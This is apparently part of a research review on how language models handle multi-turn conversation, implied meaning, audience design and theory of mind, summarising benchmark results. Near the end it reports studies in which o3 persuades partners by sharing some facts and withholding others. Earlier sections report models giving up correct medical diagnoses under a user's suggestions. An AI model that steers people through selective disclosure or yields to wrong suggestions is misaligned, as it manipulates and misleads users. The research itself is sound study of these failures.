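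Several results fit this suspicion. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the eight models overall, had the best score on split tool-call tasks, 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41%. In Laban and colleagues' study, which also judged each reply separately, Llama 3.3 70B scored 71% on these tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36%. Li and colleagues found that blanking out earlier replies helped far more with tool calls than with any other task, probably because a model that can't see its earlier calls is likely to make all of them at the end.

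The drop in accuracy when users reveal details gradually also varies between tests. On school mathematics, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95% to 77% in Intent-Eval's plain split version, whereas GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 96% when Tack and colleagues' simulated user revealed details without changing anything. The conversations differ in the number of pieces and in how the simulated user talks, and either difference could affect the scores. The 36-point loss is best read as a result for one style of conversation. The smaller differences between the Intent-Eval versions are more trustworthy because those versions share their tasks and most of their set-up.

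### Wrong suggestions in medical conversations

A patient who reads about symptoms online may suggest one possible illness after another to a chat model. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, imitated this with multiple-choice questions from medical exams and published case reports. The model first chooses between the right diagnosis and a wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another wrong diagnosis and asks whether it wants to stick or switch. This repeats until the wrong options run out. The model passes if it never switches.

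If a model sticks with the right answer 90% of the time at each of three steps, it gets through all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Most of the 17 models did worse when the options came in steps than when they saw them all at once. Guo and colleagues call this loss a *conversation tax*, and it averaged between 14 and 17 percentage points on the three sets of questions. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, lost only 0.8 to 2.5 points.

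Some of the worst results look more like random answering than persuasion. On two of the question sets, three Qwen3 models of different sizes each kept the right answer about 13% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from a coin toss at each of three steps. These models also accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, so they probably weren't weighing the suggestions at all. Every model tested had to answer without written reasoning.

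GPT-5.2 had more trouble when the right diagnosis was missing and the correct answer was "none of the above". It rejected every wrong suggestion in 70% of cases on one set and 49% on the other two. Guo and colleagues report this as a loss of 21 to 35 points compared with seeing all the options at once. That comparison is doubtful, because their baseline figures for "none of the above" are identical, model by model, to those for picking the right diagnosis. But the final rates don't depend on the baseline, and they are low enough to worry about, because a patient may suggest several illnesses without thinking of the one they have, and the model needs to keep rejecting the wrong ones.

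### Failures in real conversations

Invented conversations can't show how often such failures happen in practice. The best evidence comes from *Hy-MultiTurn*, in which Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) identified six recurring kinds of failure in conversations from a large Chinese chatbot. They then checked a fresh sample of 1,875 conversations. The model made a substantial mistake in 1,354 of them, and 643 of those mistakes (47.5%) belonged to one of the six kinds. The others were mainly invented facts, gaps in specialist knowledge, faulty tool use and problems with refusals.

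The sample came from conversations that a filter had flagged as likely to contain problems, so 47.5% is a share of known failures and doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. It is still good evidence that losing track of a conversation is a common way for a deployed chatbot to fail.

The researchers turned the six kinds of failure into 209 new tasks in Chinese, with 12 to 76 turns each. Three of them show the range:

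- Early on, a user complains of cat hair on the couch. Some forty messages later she asks for ten easy flowers for her home and mentions lilies, which are deadly to cats.
- A company's basic monthly fee goes from 99 to 79, then to 129, and finally back to 99, while several other prices and discounts also change. The user asks for the final price list.
- A drug maker may quarantine a batch only after certain formal events, such as a signed order. None has happened, but a manager wants a table of quarantine actions for each batch.

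In the last case, the model should report what is known and what is still pending, and leave the actions out.

GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort, had the best results of 22 model configurations. It earned 77% of the available marks, weighted by importance, but met every requirement in only 41% of its answers. The second figure matters more to someone who wants to send out the price list without checking it. Both figures are low partly because Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates and dropped those that most models handled easily.

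Unlike in the earlier tests, reasoning helped here. It raised overall scores by 7 to 14 points in the five model families where the researchers could switch it on and off, though it did little for quarantine tasks. Retaining a detail isn't always enough to act on it correctly. In a pet safety task, Grok 4.5 retained the detail about the cat and identified lilies as poisonous, yet still recommended other flowers that are dangerous to cats.

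Ye and colleagues report no human baseline, and neither do the other experiments on split instructions, changing requests and wrong suggestions. A careful person with a notepad would surely do well on the onions and the price list, but someone who had to reply at once to each of 76 messages, without notes, might forget the cat too. The scores therefore show how much worse models do in conversation than with a complete instruction, but not whether people's performance would drop less.

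### Misunderstanding the user or failing to act

Geng Liu and others proposed a rival explanation in their 2026 paper *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attributed the trouble to a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. On this view, a model can do the task well when given a properly stated request, so the natural remedy is to rebuild a full instruction from the dialogue before the model starts work.

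Tack and colleagues tested this by adding to each new message a correct statement of the current request and every condition then in force. On database queries after a change of task, GPT-5.5's score rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the task came in one message. So about two-thirds of the loss disappeared once the model no longer had to work out what the user wanted. The remaining loss suggests that the older material still got in the way even when the model had the right instruction. This split is rough because the test had only 100 questions. In Laban and colleagues' recap test, a full restatement also failed to bring the models back to their single-message scores.

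Misreading the request therefore seems to cause much of the problem, at least when the task changes, but not all of it. The two explanations also overlap, because a model that answers too early has misjudged what the user wants at that moment, and its answer then becomes part of the older material.

### Training on the model's own single-message answers

Because models do well when a task arrives complete, a model can serve as its own teacher, a method known as *self-distillation*. Chen and colleagues start with two copies of a model. The teacher, which never changes, reads the complete current task in one message: four bags if the user rejected the change, two if the user accepted it. The student reads the whole conversation and writes the final answer. Training then reduces

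(1/n) Σₜ JS(Sₜ, Tₜ)

where n is the number of tokens in the student's answer, and Sₜ and Tₜ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible token at position t. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are the same. The student thus learns to continue its answer as if it had read only the active requirements. After training, it works without the teacher.

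Self-distillation raised the average score on the conversations from 40% to 51% across four open models, while ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers reached 47%. On rejected changes, self-distillation did no better than fine-tuning, and both stayed below 40%.

Some of the improvement may come from learning what the test requires. Gemma's score on split tool-call tasks rose from 40% to 83%, while its score on split programming tasks fell from 76% to 74%. If the untrained model had been making the right calls one at a time, training would have taught it to repeat them all in the last reply. That would help in this test, but running every call twice could do harm in a real booking system.

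Reinforcement learning also helps. Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with changing requests, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. In fewer than 50 training steps, its score on such conversations rose from 64% to 76%, and its score on single-message problems did not fall. Both experiments used fairly small models, so it is uncertain how much the same training would improve the strongest models.

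Self-distillation requires a complete and correct statement of the current task for every training conversation. A benchmark supplies one, but for natural conversations somebody would have to reconstruct it from the messages and decide which proposals the user had accepted. The user is in a better position to do this. Laban and colleagues advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to list everything they have requested, then paste that list into a new chat. Before pasting it, the user can check that the list includes four bags.

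## Understanding what a speaker implies

A model can list four bags only if it understands that the user turned down the change to two. People often turn down suggestions without saying no. Suppose an assistant helping with a party suggests a caterer, and the user replies, "They did my sister's wedding, and half the guests stopped for burgers on the way home." The user never says to drop the caterer, but a model that keeps the caterer's prices in the budget has misunderstood the reply. The rejection is an *implicature*, something a speaker conveys without saying it.

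### Grice's maxims and a pint of milk

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, set out the standard account of how listeners work out what a speaker implies. People in a conversation expect each other to contribute whatever its purpose requires at that point. Grice called this the *cooperative principle* and divided it into four groups of rules, or *maxims*:

- *Quantity*: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
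- *Quality*: don't say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly.

In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other answers, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." Grice also gave a general scheme for working out an implicature, which the course handout *Grice's System* reproduces. Applied to the milk, it goes roughly like this:

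1. The question was about milk. The reply, taken literally, is only about a trip.
2. Nothing suggests that the speaker has stopped cooperating, so the reply is probably relevant.
3. It would be relevant if the speaker thought that the milk had run out and planned to buy more. If there were milk in the fridge, "yes" would have been a better answer.
4. The speaker can expect the listener to see this, and has done nothing to prevent it.
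5. So the speaker means that there is no milk now but there soon will be.

The speaker can still cancel the implicature by adding "but there's a pint behind the juice", whereas someone who had said outright that there was no milk would contradict themselves by adding this.

People also break a maxim openly to imply something. If Leslie asks Jane about the man Jane was with last night and Jane replies that the latte here is unbelievable, the reply is so plainly irrelevant that Leslie can tell Jane doesn't want to discuss him.

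The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems with theories of this kind, including that they predict implicatures listeners don't draw and often don't determine which of several possible meanings the speaker intended. The reply about the supermarket, for example, might also be an offer to pick up anything else the questioner needs. Most of the inference happens in step 3, which depends less on the maxims than on knowing about fridges, shops and the people in the house.

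### Listeners who reason about speakers

The Rational Speech Act model turns Grice's reasoning into a calculation with probabilities. It has three parts, which Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, describes following work by Noah Goodman, Michael Frank and Judith Degen. A *literal listener* considers only what the words mean. A *speaker* chooses words that would lead this listener to the right meaning. A *pragmatic listener* hears the words and works backwards to what such a speaker probably meant. In a simple version, the literal listener's probability L₀(m | u) is the same for every meaning m that fits the utterance u, and

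S(u | m) ∝ exp( α [ log L₀(m | u) − C(u) ] )

L₁(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m)

S is the probability that the speaker chooses u to convey m, and C(u) is the effort of saying u. α is the speaker's *rationality*, or how strongly the speaker favours the best wording. L₁ is the pragmatic listener's conclusion, and P(m) is how likely m was before anyone spoke. The sign ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1.

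Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table, and the speaker may use one word to pick one out. All words cost nothing, all objects are equally likely, and α is 1. On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives the two blue objects 0.5 each. With these settings, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to how often it would lead the literal listener to the right object:

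| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A speaker who means the blue circle prefers "circle", because that word fits nothing else, but no single word picks out the blue square. The speaker therefore says "blue" with probability 1/2 for the square and 1/3 for the circle. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" scales these numbers to sum to 1, which gives the square 0.6 and the circle 0.4. If α is 2, the square's share rises to 0.71. Context can also reverse the result. With α back at 1, the circle gets 0.57 if it was twice as likely as the square before the speaker spoke.

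*Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "some of the apples are red", which suggests that some are not. The same calculation explains why. If all were red, the speaker would probably have said "all". With two possible situations, two possible words and the settings above, the pragmatic listener gives "not all" a probability of 0.75.

This simple version would also give 0.75 for "warm" implying "not hot", since the two pairs of words have the same structure. But according to *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), people often draw a weaker inference from "warm" than from "some". Researchers can fit this result only by changing the model's priors, costs or list of alternatives. The model also needs a list of everything the speaker might have said or meant, which is easy to write for three objects but not for a conversation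 about milk.

Nobody has written such a list for language models, but they may learn some implicatures from what tends to come next in text. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) points out that a story in which someone says "It's cold in here" may go on to describe another person closing a window.

### "I have to work"

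In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest kind of implicature, an indirect yes or no. In one item, Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and he responds, "I have to work". The researchers completed each exchange with "which means no" and "which means yes", and counted a model as correct if it gave the right version a higher probability. They couldn't get probabilities from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so they had those models write the answer. Guessing would score 50%. Twenty people, with five answering each of the 600 items, averaged 86.2%.

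The original GPT-3 scored 58% without examples, and BlenderBot, a model fine-tuned on conversations, scored 53%, so learning from dialogue was evidently not enough. Models fine-tuned on many different instructions did much better, including a version of GPT-3 that scored 72%. Other differences in training could have contributed, but two models from Cohere differ only in this fine-tuning. With five examples in the context, the fine-tuned model scored 75% and the original scored 65%.

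GPT-4 scored 82%. When the examples included written reasoning, it scored 86.5%, level with the average person. In one test question, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong under all six phrasings of the task, but right under five of the six when it reasoned first.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models and 374 people with multiple-choice questions about seven phenomena, including irony, white lies and jokes. The wrong options represented different kinds of mistake, so a wrong answer showed how a model had erred. For Jane's remark about the latte, the literal option was that she thought it the best in town, and another option was that the man made unbelievable lattes. The best models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did nearly as well as people on some tasks, and when they were wrong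 they mostly chose the literal option, as people did. These models did worst on humour, irony and remarks that broke conversational maxims. Text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline only 55% of the time.

When Hu and colleagues scrambled the words in the stories, the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. The models must have got many answers from the vocabulary alone, without following who did what to whom. The researchers did not test people on the scrambled stories, but expected the scrambling to confuse them.

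### Sitcom dialogue in English and Chinese

The newest broad test, from November 2026, reuses both sets of questions and adds harder ones. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, put 943 multiple-choice items in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese to eight models. Each language has three groups of items:

- 165 purpose-written items, nearly all of Hu and colleagues' type.
- 718 brief exchanges with an implied yes or no, from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used.
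- 60 longer pieces of dialogue, from *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese, which test humour, irony and broken maxims.

In one of the longer items, Tom arrives just as Mark is ready to leave. Tom protests that he only just got there, and Mark replies, "Good, perfect timing." The right answer is that Mark means Tom can now take him straight home.

Cao and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to the minimum. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash did best, averaging 97.5% on the purpose-written English tasks and 86.4% on those taken from dialogue. Part of that drop arises because the two averages cover different phenomena. But on humour, irony and maxims, which appear in both groups, Gemini's score still fell from 98.6% to 86.7%. Every other model also did worse on the dialogue tasks, in both languages.

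Only the longer dialogues have human scores, which come from ten native speakers of each language at the University of Cambridge. The table shows the percentage of these items that people and three of the models answered correctly.

| Longer dialogues | People | Gemini-3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 66 | 78 | 62 | 27 |
| English irony | 85 | 95 | 85 | 48 |
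| English maxims | 79 | 87 | 65 | 47 |
| Chinese humour | 66.5 | 85 | 78 | 10 |
| Chinese irony | 90 | 95 | 78 | 35 |
| Chinese maxims | 91 | 90 | 88 | 23 |

Gemini beat the average person in five rows and practically tied in the sixth. Each row has only 20 items, worth five points each, so a lead of eight or ten points is about two items. The differences between the models are much larger. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, did worse on Chinese jokes than random guessing among the five options would have.

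Gemini got 86% on the brief exchanges in English. PILAPS has no human score for these, but Ruis and colleagues also used most of the items, and their volunteers averaged 86.2%. Gemini is therefore probably about level with people there as well, though the two studies asked the question differently.

### Literal readings and how prompts change them

When models got the longer dialogues wrong, they were more likely than people to choose the literal reading. In one irony item, a man with a stiff neck says he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing oil on him, and the literal option is that he looks forward to his massage. The table gives the share of wrong answers that were literal.

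| | Humour | Irony | Maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, English | 38% | 54% | 65% |
| People, English | 21% | 45% | 60% |
| Models, Chinese | 30% | 76% | 36% |
| People, Chinese | 12% | 15% | 17% |

The English differences for irony and maxims are modest, and the Chinese human figures for those two tasks are each based on about 20 wrong answers. The model figures pool all eight models, so they mostly reflect the weaker ones. Gemini made 24 of the 726 English errors. On the Chinese dialogues, it was the only model whose errors were not mainly literal.

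Cao and colleagues tried two ways of making the models write before answering. General step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy on the brief exchanges by 4.5 points but slightly raised the share of literal errors. Writing about what the speaker thought, felt or wanted reduced the share of literal errors and improved accuracy on the longer dialogues by 4.6 points. But on the purpose-written items, the remaining errors shifted towards other wrong interpretations, so a model can avoid the literal reading and still get the meaning wrong. Gemini did slightly worse overall with either method, so more written reasoning probably wouldn't have raised its scores.

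Explaining Grice's theory in the prompt can also help a model. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) gave models a short summary of the theory and told them to reason by it. Accuracy on five of Hu and colleagues' seven tasks rose by 3 to 10 points, with the biggest gains on irony, and GPT-4o passed the human score. Just naming the theory raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points in larger models, so these models had evidently learned something about Grice in training that they did not use unprompted. A summary of Relevance Theory, a later account in which listeners weigh what they gain from a remark against the effort of interpreting it, usually helped a little less. Sato and colleagues suspect that this is because Grice appears more often in the training text, not because his theory is better.

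### From choosing an answer to replying

A high score on these tests is weaker evidence of conversational ability than it seems, partly because models may have seen the questions in training. Hu and colleagues' materials have been online for years, and exposure to them could explain part of Gemini's 97.5%, which is well above the human score. *PragReST* (2026) reports that people scored 86.4% on its selection of these questions, and that a model with only 14 billion parameters reached 85.8% after extra training in pragmatic reasoning.

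The sitcom questions are new, but they use dialogue that had already been broadcast. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes without changing the lines. On the humour questions, the correct answer is the original punchline. In one scene, a man who has just broken up with his girlfriend asks what the bright side is, and the answer is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." A model that has memorised the script can pick this line without recognising why it is funny. Whether this happened is unknown, but memorisation would help most on humour, where Gemini's lead over people was largest.

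The options also give hints. A model that would never have thought of Mark's lift home may recognise it as the best of four suggestions. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam on translation into English and on two kinds of question. In one, the model chose among four interpretations of a remark. In the other, it read a single interpretation and had to label it as supported by the remark, contradicted by it or neither. All five models did better with four interpretations than with one in all four languages. The best overall, Gemma-4-31B, scored 86% with four interpretations and 43% with one, even though a random guess is more likely to be right with three possible answers than with four.

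Part of that gap may come from the labels, because it isn't obvious whether a figure of speech contradicts its literal reading or is neutral towards it. Singh and colleagues report no human score to show how people handle the distinction. But when the right label was "contradicts", the models answered "supports" 54% of the time, usually because they had taken the remark literally.

Some of these mistakes would matter to anyone relying on an assistant. A Hindi speaker who answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try") is politely declining, but the models predicted that she would come. An assistant that made this mistake while organising a dinner would book too many seats. When a Tamil mother tells departing guests to wet their hands before they go, she is inviting them to stay and eat, which none of the five models understood. All five were open models reading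 the languages in Latin letters, as people often type them. They did somewhat better overall in the native scripts.

How well a model does in one language doesn't reliably predict how well it does in another, at least for weaker models. In PILAPS, the three Llama models averaged 57% in English and 44% in Chinese, while the four models from Chinese developers did slightly better in Chinese than in English. Gemini's score was less than a point lower in Chinese than in English.

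In conversation, a model must also respond appropriately to what a speaker implies. Ruis and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, "Have you seen my phone?" It replied, "Yes, I have seen your phone." The same model might well have picked "The user wants to know where the phone is" from a list. A single remark can also imply several things. If Esther asks to borrow Juan's stapler and he says, "Here's the key to my office", he implies that she may use the stapler, that it is in the office and that the office is locked. A model could get full marks on a yes-or-no test by inferring only the first of these, but Esther needs all three to borrow the stapler.

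*Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) comes closer to actual use because it had people judge whole replies. The messages included indirect requests such as "I don't know how to start this assignment", which calls for guidance and not just sympathy. People rated replies as more relevant and of higher quality when the prompt had directed the model to the implied intent, and a second group preferred these replies in paired comparisons. The prompt also contained other guidance, so the improvement may not all come from attention to implicature. Still, it suggests that the models were not using all of their ability when they replied without this prompt.

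### Whether people are the right yardstick

Gvoždiak objects to testing language models with Grice's theory because it explains how rational people cooperate and assumes that speakers aim at the truth, whereas a language model produces probable text. He would start from what the model was built to do, citing work by Thomas McCoy and others, who found that models do better on tasks that are common in their training text and on questions whose right answer is a likely string of words. Among theories of pragmatics, he prefers probabilistic ones such as the Rational Speech Act model, because they deal with degrees and with how well words serve a goal.

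The preference for that model is a little awkward because, as Gvoždiak acknowledges, its speaker is also an idealised, cooperative person. "Probable text" is also an incomplete description of chat models that developers have trained further on human preferences and checkable tasks. The user is human, so if she declines an invitation with "I'll try", the assistant needs to reach the same conclusion a person would, however it gets there.

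The objection applies more strongly to what people infer from a good score. Someone who understands 97% of a set of ironic remarks will probably do about as well with new remarks in a new setting. McCoy's findings suggest that a model's success depends more on how familiar the material is, and the poor results on Tamil and Punjabi idioms fit that.

Human scores can also mislead when readers treat the answer key as the truth. People agreed with the scriptwriters' punchlines only two-thirds of the time. Gemini agreed with them more often, but that does not show that it has a better sense of humour.

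People in these tests have only the text to go on, just as a model does, but in daily life they have much more. Fried and colleagues stress that language models have little direct access to the surroundings and shared history that speakers rely on, and Gvoždiak argues that users have to supply this context themselves. For example, a friend who hears "It's a bit cold in this room" can see the open window, but an assistant that controls the windows and has no camera or sensor must be told that one is open. The user might as well ask it directly to close the window.

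## Telling a partner what they need to know

An assistant often has information that the user lacks, and it has to decide what to mention. Suppose a woman is taking her father, who uses a walking frame, to a restaurant that she chose but has never visited. The assistant has found that the restaurant's front door has steps and that there is a level entrance in Mill Lane, where visitors have to ring the bell. To write a useful message, it must estimate what she already knows and include only what she still needs to know.

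| Message | Effect on her |
|---|---|
| "Use the other entrance." | Too short. She doesn't know where it is, or why she should use it. |
| "Your table is for four people on Friday at seven. The restaurant is at 12 High Street and serves Italian food. The front door has three steps. There is also a level entrance in Mill Lane, where visitors should ring the bell." | Too long. She knew the first half already and may stop reading before the second. |
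| "The front door has steps, but there's a level entrance in Mill Lane. Ring the bell there." | Fits. |

Her brother, who once took a pram there, might need only the first message. Linguists call this tailoring *audience design*. People don't always manage it either. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025) describes how speakers sometimes rely on their own perspective and ignore what the listener can't see.

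The woman has an easier task than the writer, who had to choose among everything that could be said. She only has to work out what the writer meant by the finished message. A model can therefore do well on tests of implied meaning and still write unhelpful messages.

### Judging a reply and writing one

Anyone asked "How old is the current king of France?" should point out that France has no king. That reply is easy to recognise as a good one once it is written, but writing it requires noticing the false assumption, deciding not to answer the question as asked, and wording the correction. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, use this example to explain why they had models both judge and produce language on the same items. They tested 14 models, but only three of them on the task closest to the example.

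In that task, models answered politically sensitive questions in German that contained a false assumption. They also judged whether written answers accepted or rejected the assumption. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption in only 2% of its answers, but its judgments were correct more than 30% of the time. The comparison favours judging, however, because the judging prompt stated the false assumption, whereas a model answering the question had to notice it unaided.

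In the other two tasks, speaking means supplying a single word. In the second, the model chooses between words such as "the" and "a", as in "the sun" rather than "a sun". Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points better at judging the finished sentences than at choosing the word. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but scored 14 and 18 points lower as judges. In the third, the model completes a logical conclusion with a colour. GPT-5 got the highest possible score in both roles. Only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments came in a format that the scoring program could read, so its score of 5% as a judge doesn't measure how well it judges logic.

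So the pattern of judging well but speaking poorly fits mainly the smaller open models. It mostly disappears in the strongest models in the study, at least when speaking means supplying one word. These tasks also don't test audience design, since the right answer is the same whoever is listening.

### Clues for a number between hot and cold

In the party game Wavelength, one player sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a short clue to help another player guess it. When the number was 70 on that scale, one person gave the clue "early winter", and people guessed 76 on average.

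*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) turned the game into 100 problems and recruited 708 people to write clues and make guesses. The best models were nearly as accurate as people at guessing from human clues. To test the models' own clues, the researchers mostly had the model Qwen3 32B guess from them. They also had people guess from Qwen's clues, collecting five guesses per problem. The table shows the average distance between the guesses and the target, so lower is better.

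| Source of the clue | People guessing | Qwen guessing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen, answering at once | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, reasoning first | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning and then imagining the listener | 11.6 | 6.8 |

The last row uses the listener model from the theory of implied meaning. Qwen produces 32 candidate clues, and the software weights each one:

P(clue | target) ∝ S(clue | target) × L(target | clue)

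S is how likely Qwen was to offer the clue, and L is how likely Qwen would be to guess the target from it. This step helped a lot. On a scale from short to long with a target of 60, Qwen's immediate clue was "jeans", which led people to guess 84. Its clue after reasoning was "poem", and people guessed 20. With the imagined listener, it offered "novella", and people guessed 49. A person's clue, "Hollywood movie", led to an average guess of 59.

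When Qwen did the guessing, its best clues worked clearly better than people's, but human guessers did worse with them than with human clues. The method used Qwen itself as the imagined listener, so it picked clues that would work for Qwen. This is a reason for caution about any study in which models both write the messages and judge how well they work.

The human figure of 9.0 may overstate how well people usually write clues. The researchers had several people write clues for each problem and kept whichever led to the best guesses, and the comparison seems to use those. Qwen is also a mid-sized model from 2025, and the researchers did not have people guess from the clues of the larger models in the study, such as GPT-4.1.

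### Three directors and one builder

A Wavelength clue is a single message, but *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studied longer exchanges in a simulated building task, with language models in every role. Three directors each see one side of a block structure, three blocks wide and three layers high. At each of 20 turns, a builder receives three instructions, chooses one to follow, and places or removes one block. The builder can also ask for clarification. The software picks the speakers at random, so one director may speak twice in a turn and another not at all.

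The researchers first removed the differences in knowledge to find out how hard the building task was on its own. In one version, a single builder saw all three sides and worked alone. In the other, directors still gave the instructions, but everyone could see everything. Some boards started partly built, so the table gives both the share of the structure that was correct at the end and the percentage-point gain from the start.

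| Model | Builder alone: finished | Builder alone: gain | With directors: finished | With directors: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.2% | 62.4 | 39.9% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.4% | 63.5 | 45.9% | 16.1 |

Passing instructions between agents evidently hurt performance even when no agent had private information. But the software also offered the lone builder three correct moves to choose from at every step, so the difference between 93.4% and 45.9% includes the value of those hints, and the study doesn't show how much of it comes from communication. The two versions with directors make a cleaner comparison. The gain for an all-GPT-4.1-mini team fell from 10.1 points to 5.8 when each director could see only one side.

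VanderHoeven and colleagues used Grice's maxims to predict how instructions would fail. If an instruction is untrue or irrelevant, the builder has no correct move, so they expected the attempted move to fail outright, for instance because nothing supports the block. A correct move does exist when an instruction gives too much or too little information or has several possible readings. They expected the builder to make a legal move then, but often the wrong one.

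| Maxim broken | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (truth) | The director gets a block's colour, size or layer wrong | More failed moves |
| Relation (relevance) | The director's side is finished, but the director asks for changes anyway | More failed moves |
| Quantity (amount) | The director writes far more than necessary | More failed and more wrong moves with GPT-4.1-mini as builder, little effect with GPT-5.4-mini |
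| Manner (clarity) | The director gives two instructions in one turn | Almost no effect |

The first two predictions held up well. The third was only partly right, because long messages caused outright failures too. The failure counts also include every turn when the builder asked for clarification, although a question may be the best response to a confusing instruction.

The mathematical version of the theory scores how much of a director's knowledge the builder can recover. It divides the number of true facts in the message by the number of different facts the message contains or the builder still needs. If a director's side lacks four blocks and the message correctly describes one, the score is 1/4. If the wording also allows one wrong reading, the score is 1/5. Only a message that describes all four blocks can score 1, but the builder can place just one block per turn. The score therefore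 penalises a director for giving instructions one at a time, as a considerate person probably would.

The task comes from recordings of people building with real blocks, but the study gives no completion scores for people. These fairly small models instructed each other badly, but the results don't show how well they would instruct a person.

### Sally's marble

A director has to work out what the builder doesn't know, which takes theory of mind. In the classic test of this ability, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and somebody moves the marble to a box. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move.

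Language models trailed people on early versions of such tests. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) cites several papers, including one from 2022 by Maarten Sap and others, which suggested that even good scores might come from shortcuts. GPT-4 later solved about as many of these problems as six-year-old children, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), but it sometimes failed on altered versions. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made small but obvious changes in 2023, such as making the bag transparent, a model still answered that the person expected chocolate.

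In newer tests, models have to act on such reasoning. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to make a character hold a particular belief. For example, to make Sally think the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, the model has to send her out of the room before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, although its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at producing false beliefs than at answering questions about them. Its odds of success were about an eighth as high, comparable to a success rate of 33% instead of 80%. GPT-5 did about equally well at both.

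In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games in which players try to predict each other's choices. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer, played by an adaptive program, chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. GPT-4.1 earned much less until the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own, which raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, level with people. GPT-4.1 could evidently reason about its opponent but hadn't been doing so unprompted.

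### Using what the partner knows while talking

Neither of those studies involved conversation. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human volunteers each try to persuade a partner to choose one of three policy proposals. The partner did not know four of the nine facts about the proposals. A partner who learned two particular facts would prefer the persuader's favourite, but one who learned all four would prefer a different proposal. The persuader therefore had to share those two facts and withhold the other two.

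In the first experiment, the partner was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. When o3 could see what the partner knew and valued, it did extremely well. When it had to find this out by talking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well in both versions. o3 could select what to say and stop there, but it didn't find out what its partner was missing. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) reports much the same pattern of results for the older o1-preview.

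o3 was more successful than people at persuading human partners, and its advantage was statistically significant when it was told what the partner knew and valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric can persuade people without careful tailoring. An assistant's success at persuading people is therefore poor evidence that it knows what they need to hear.

Methods that raise a model's scores on story tests don't necessarily improve its conversation either. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four such prompting and training methods on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* None significantly improved the models' performance in goal-directed conversations with simulated users. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of school and university questions was 83.2% before and between 82.6% and 83.4% afterwards. Its ratings in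 emotional-support conversations did improve, but only slightly. Both models are old now, and stronger ones may make better use of these methods.

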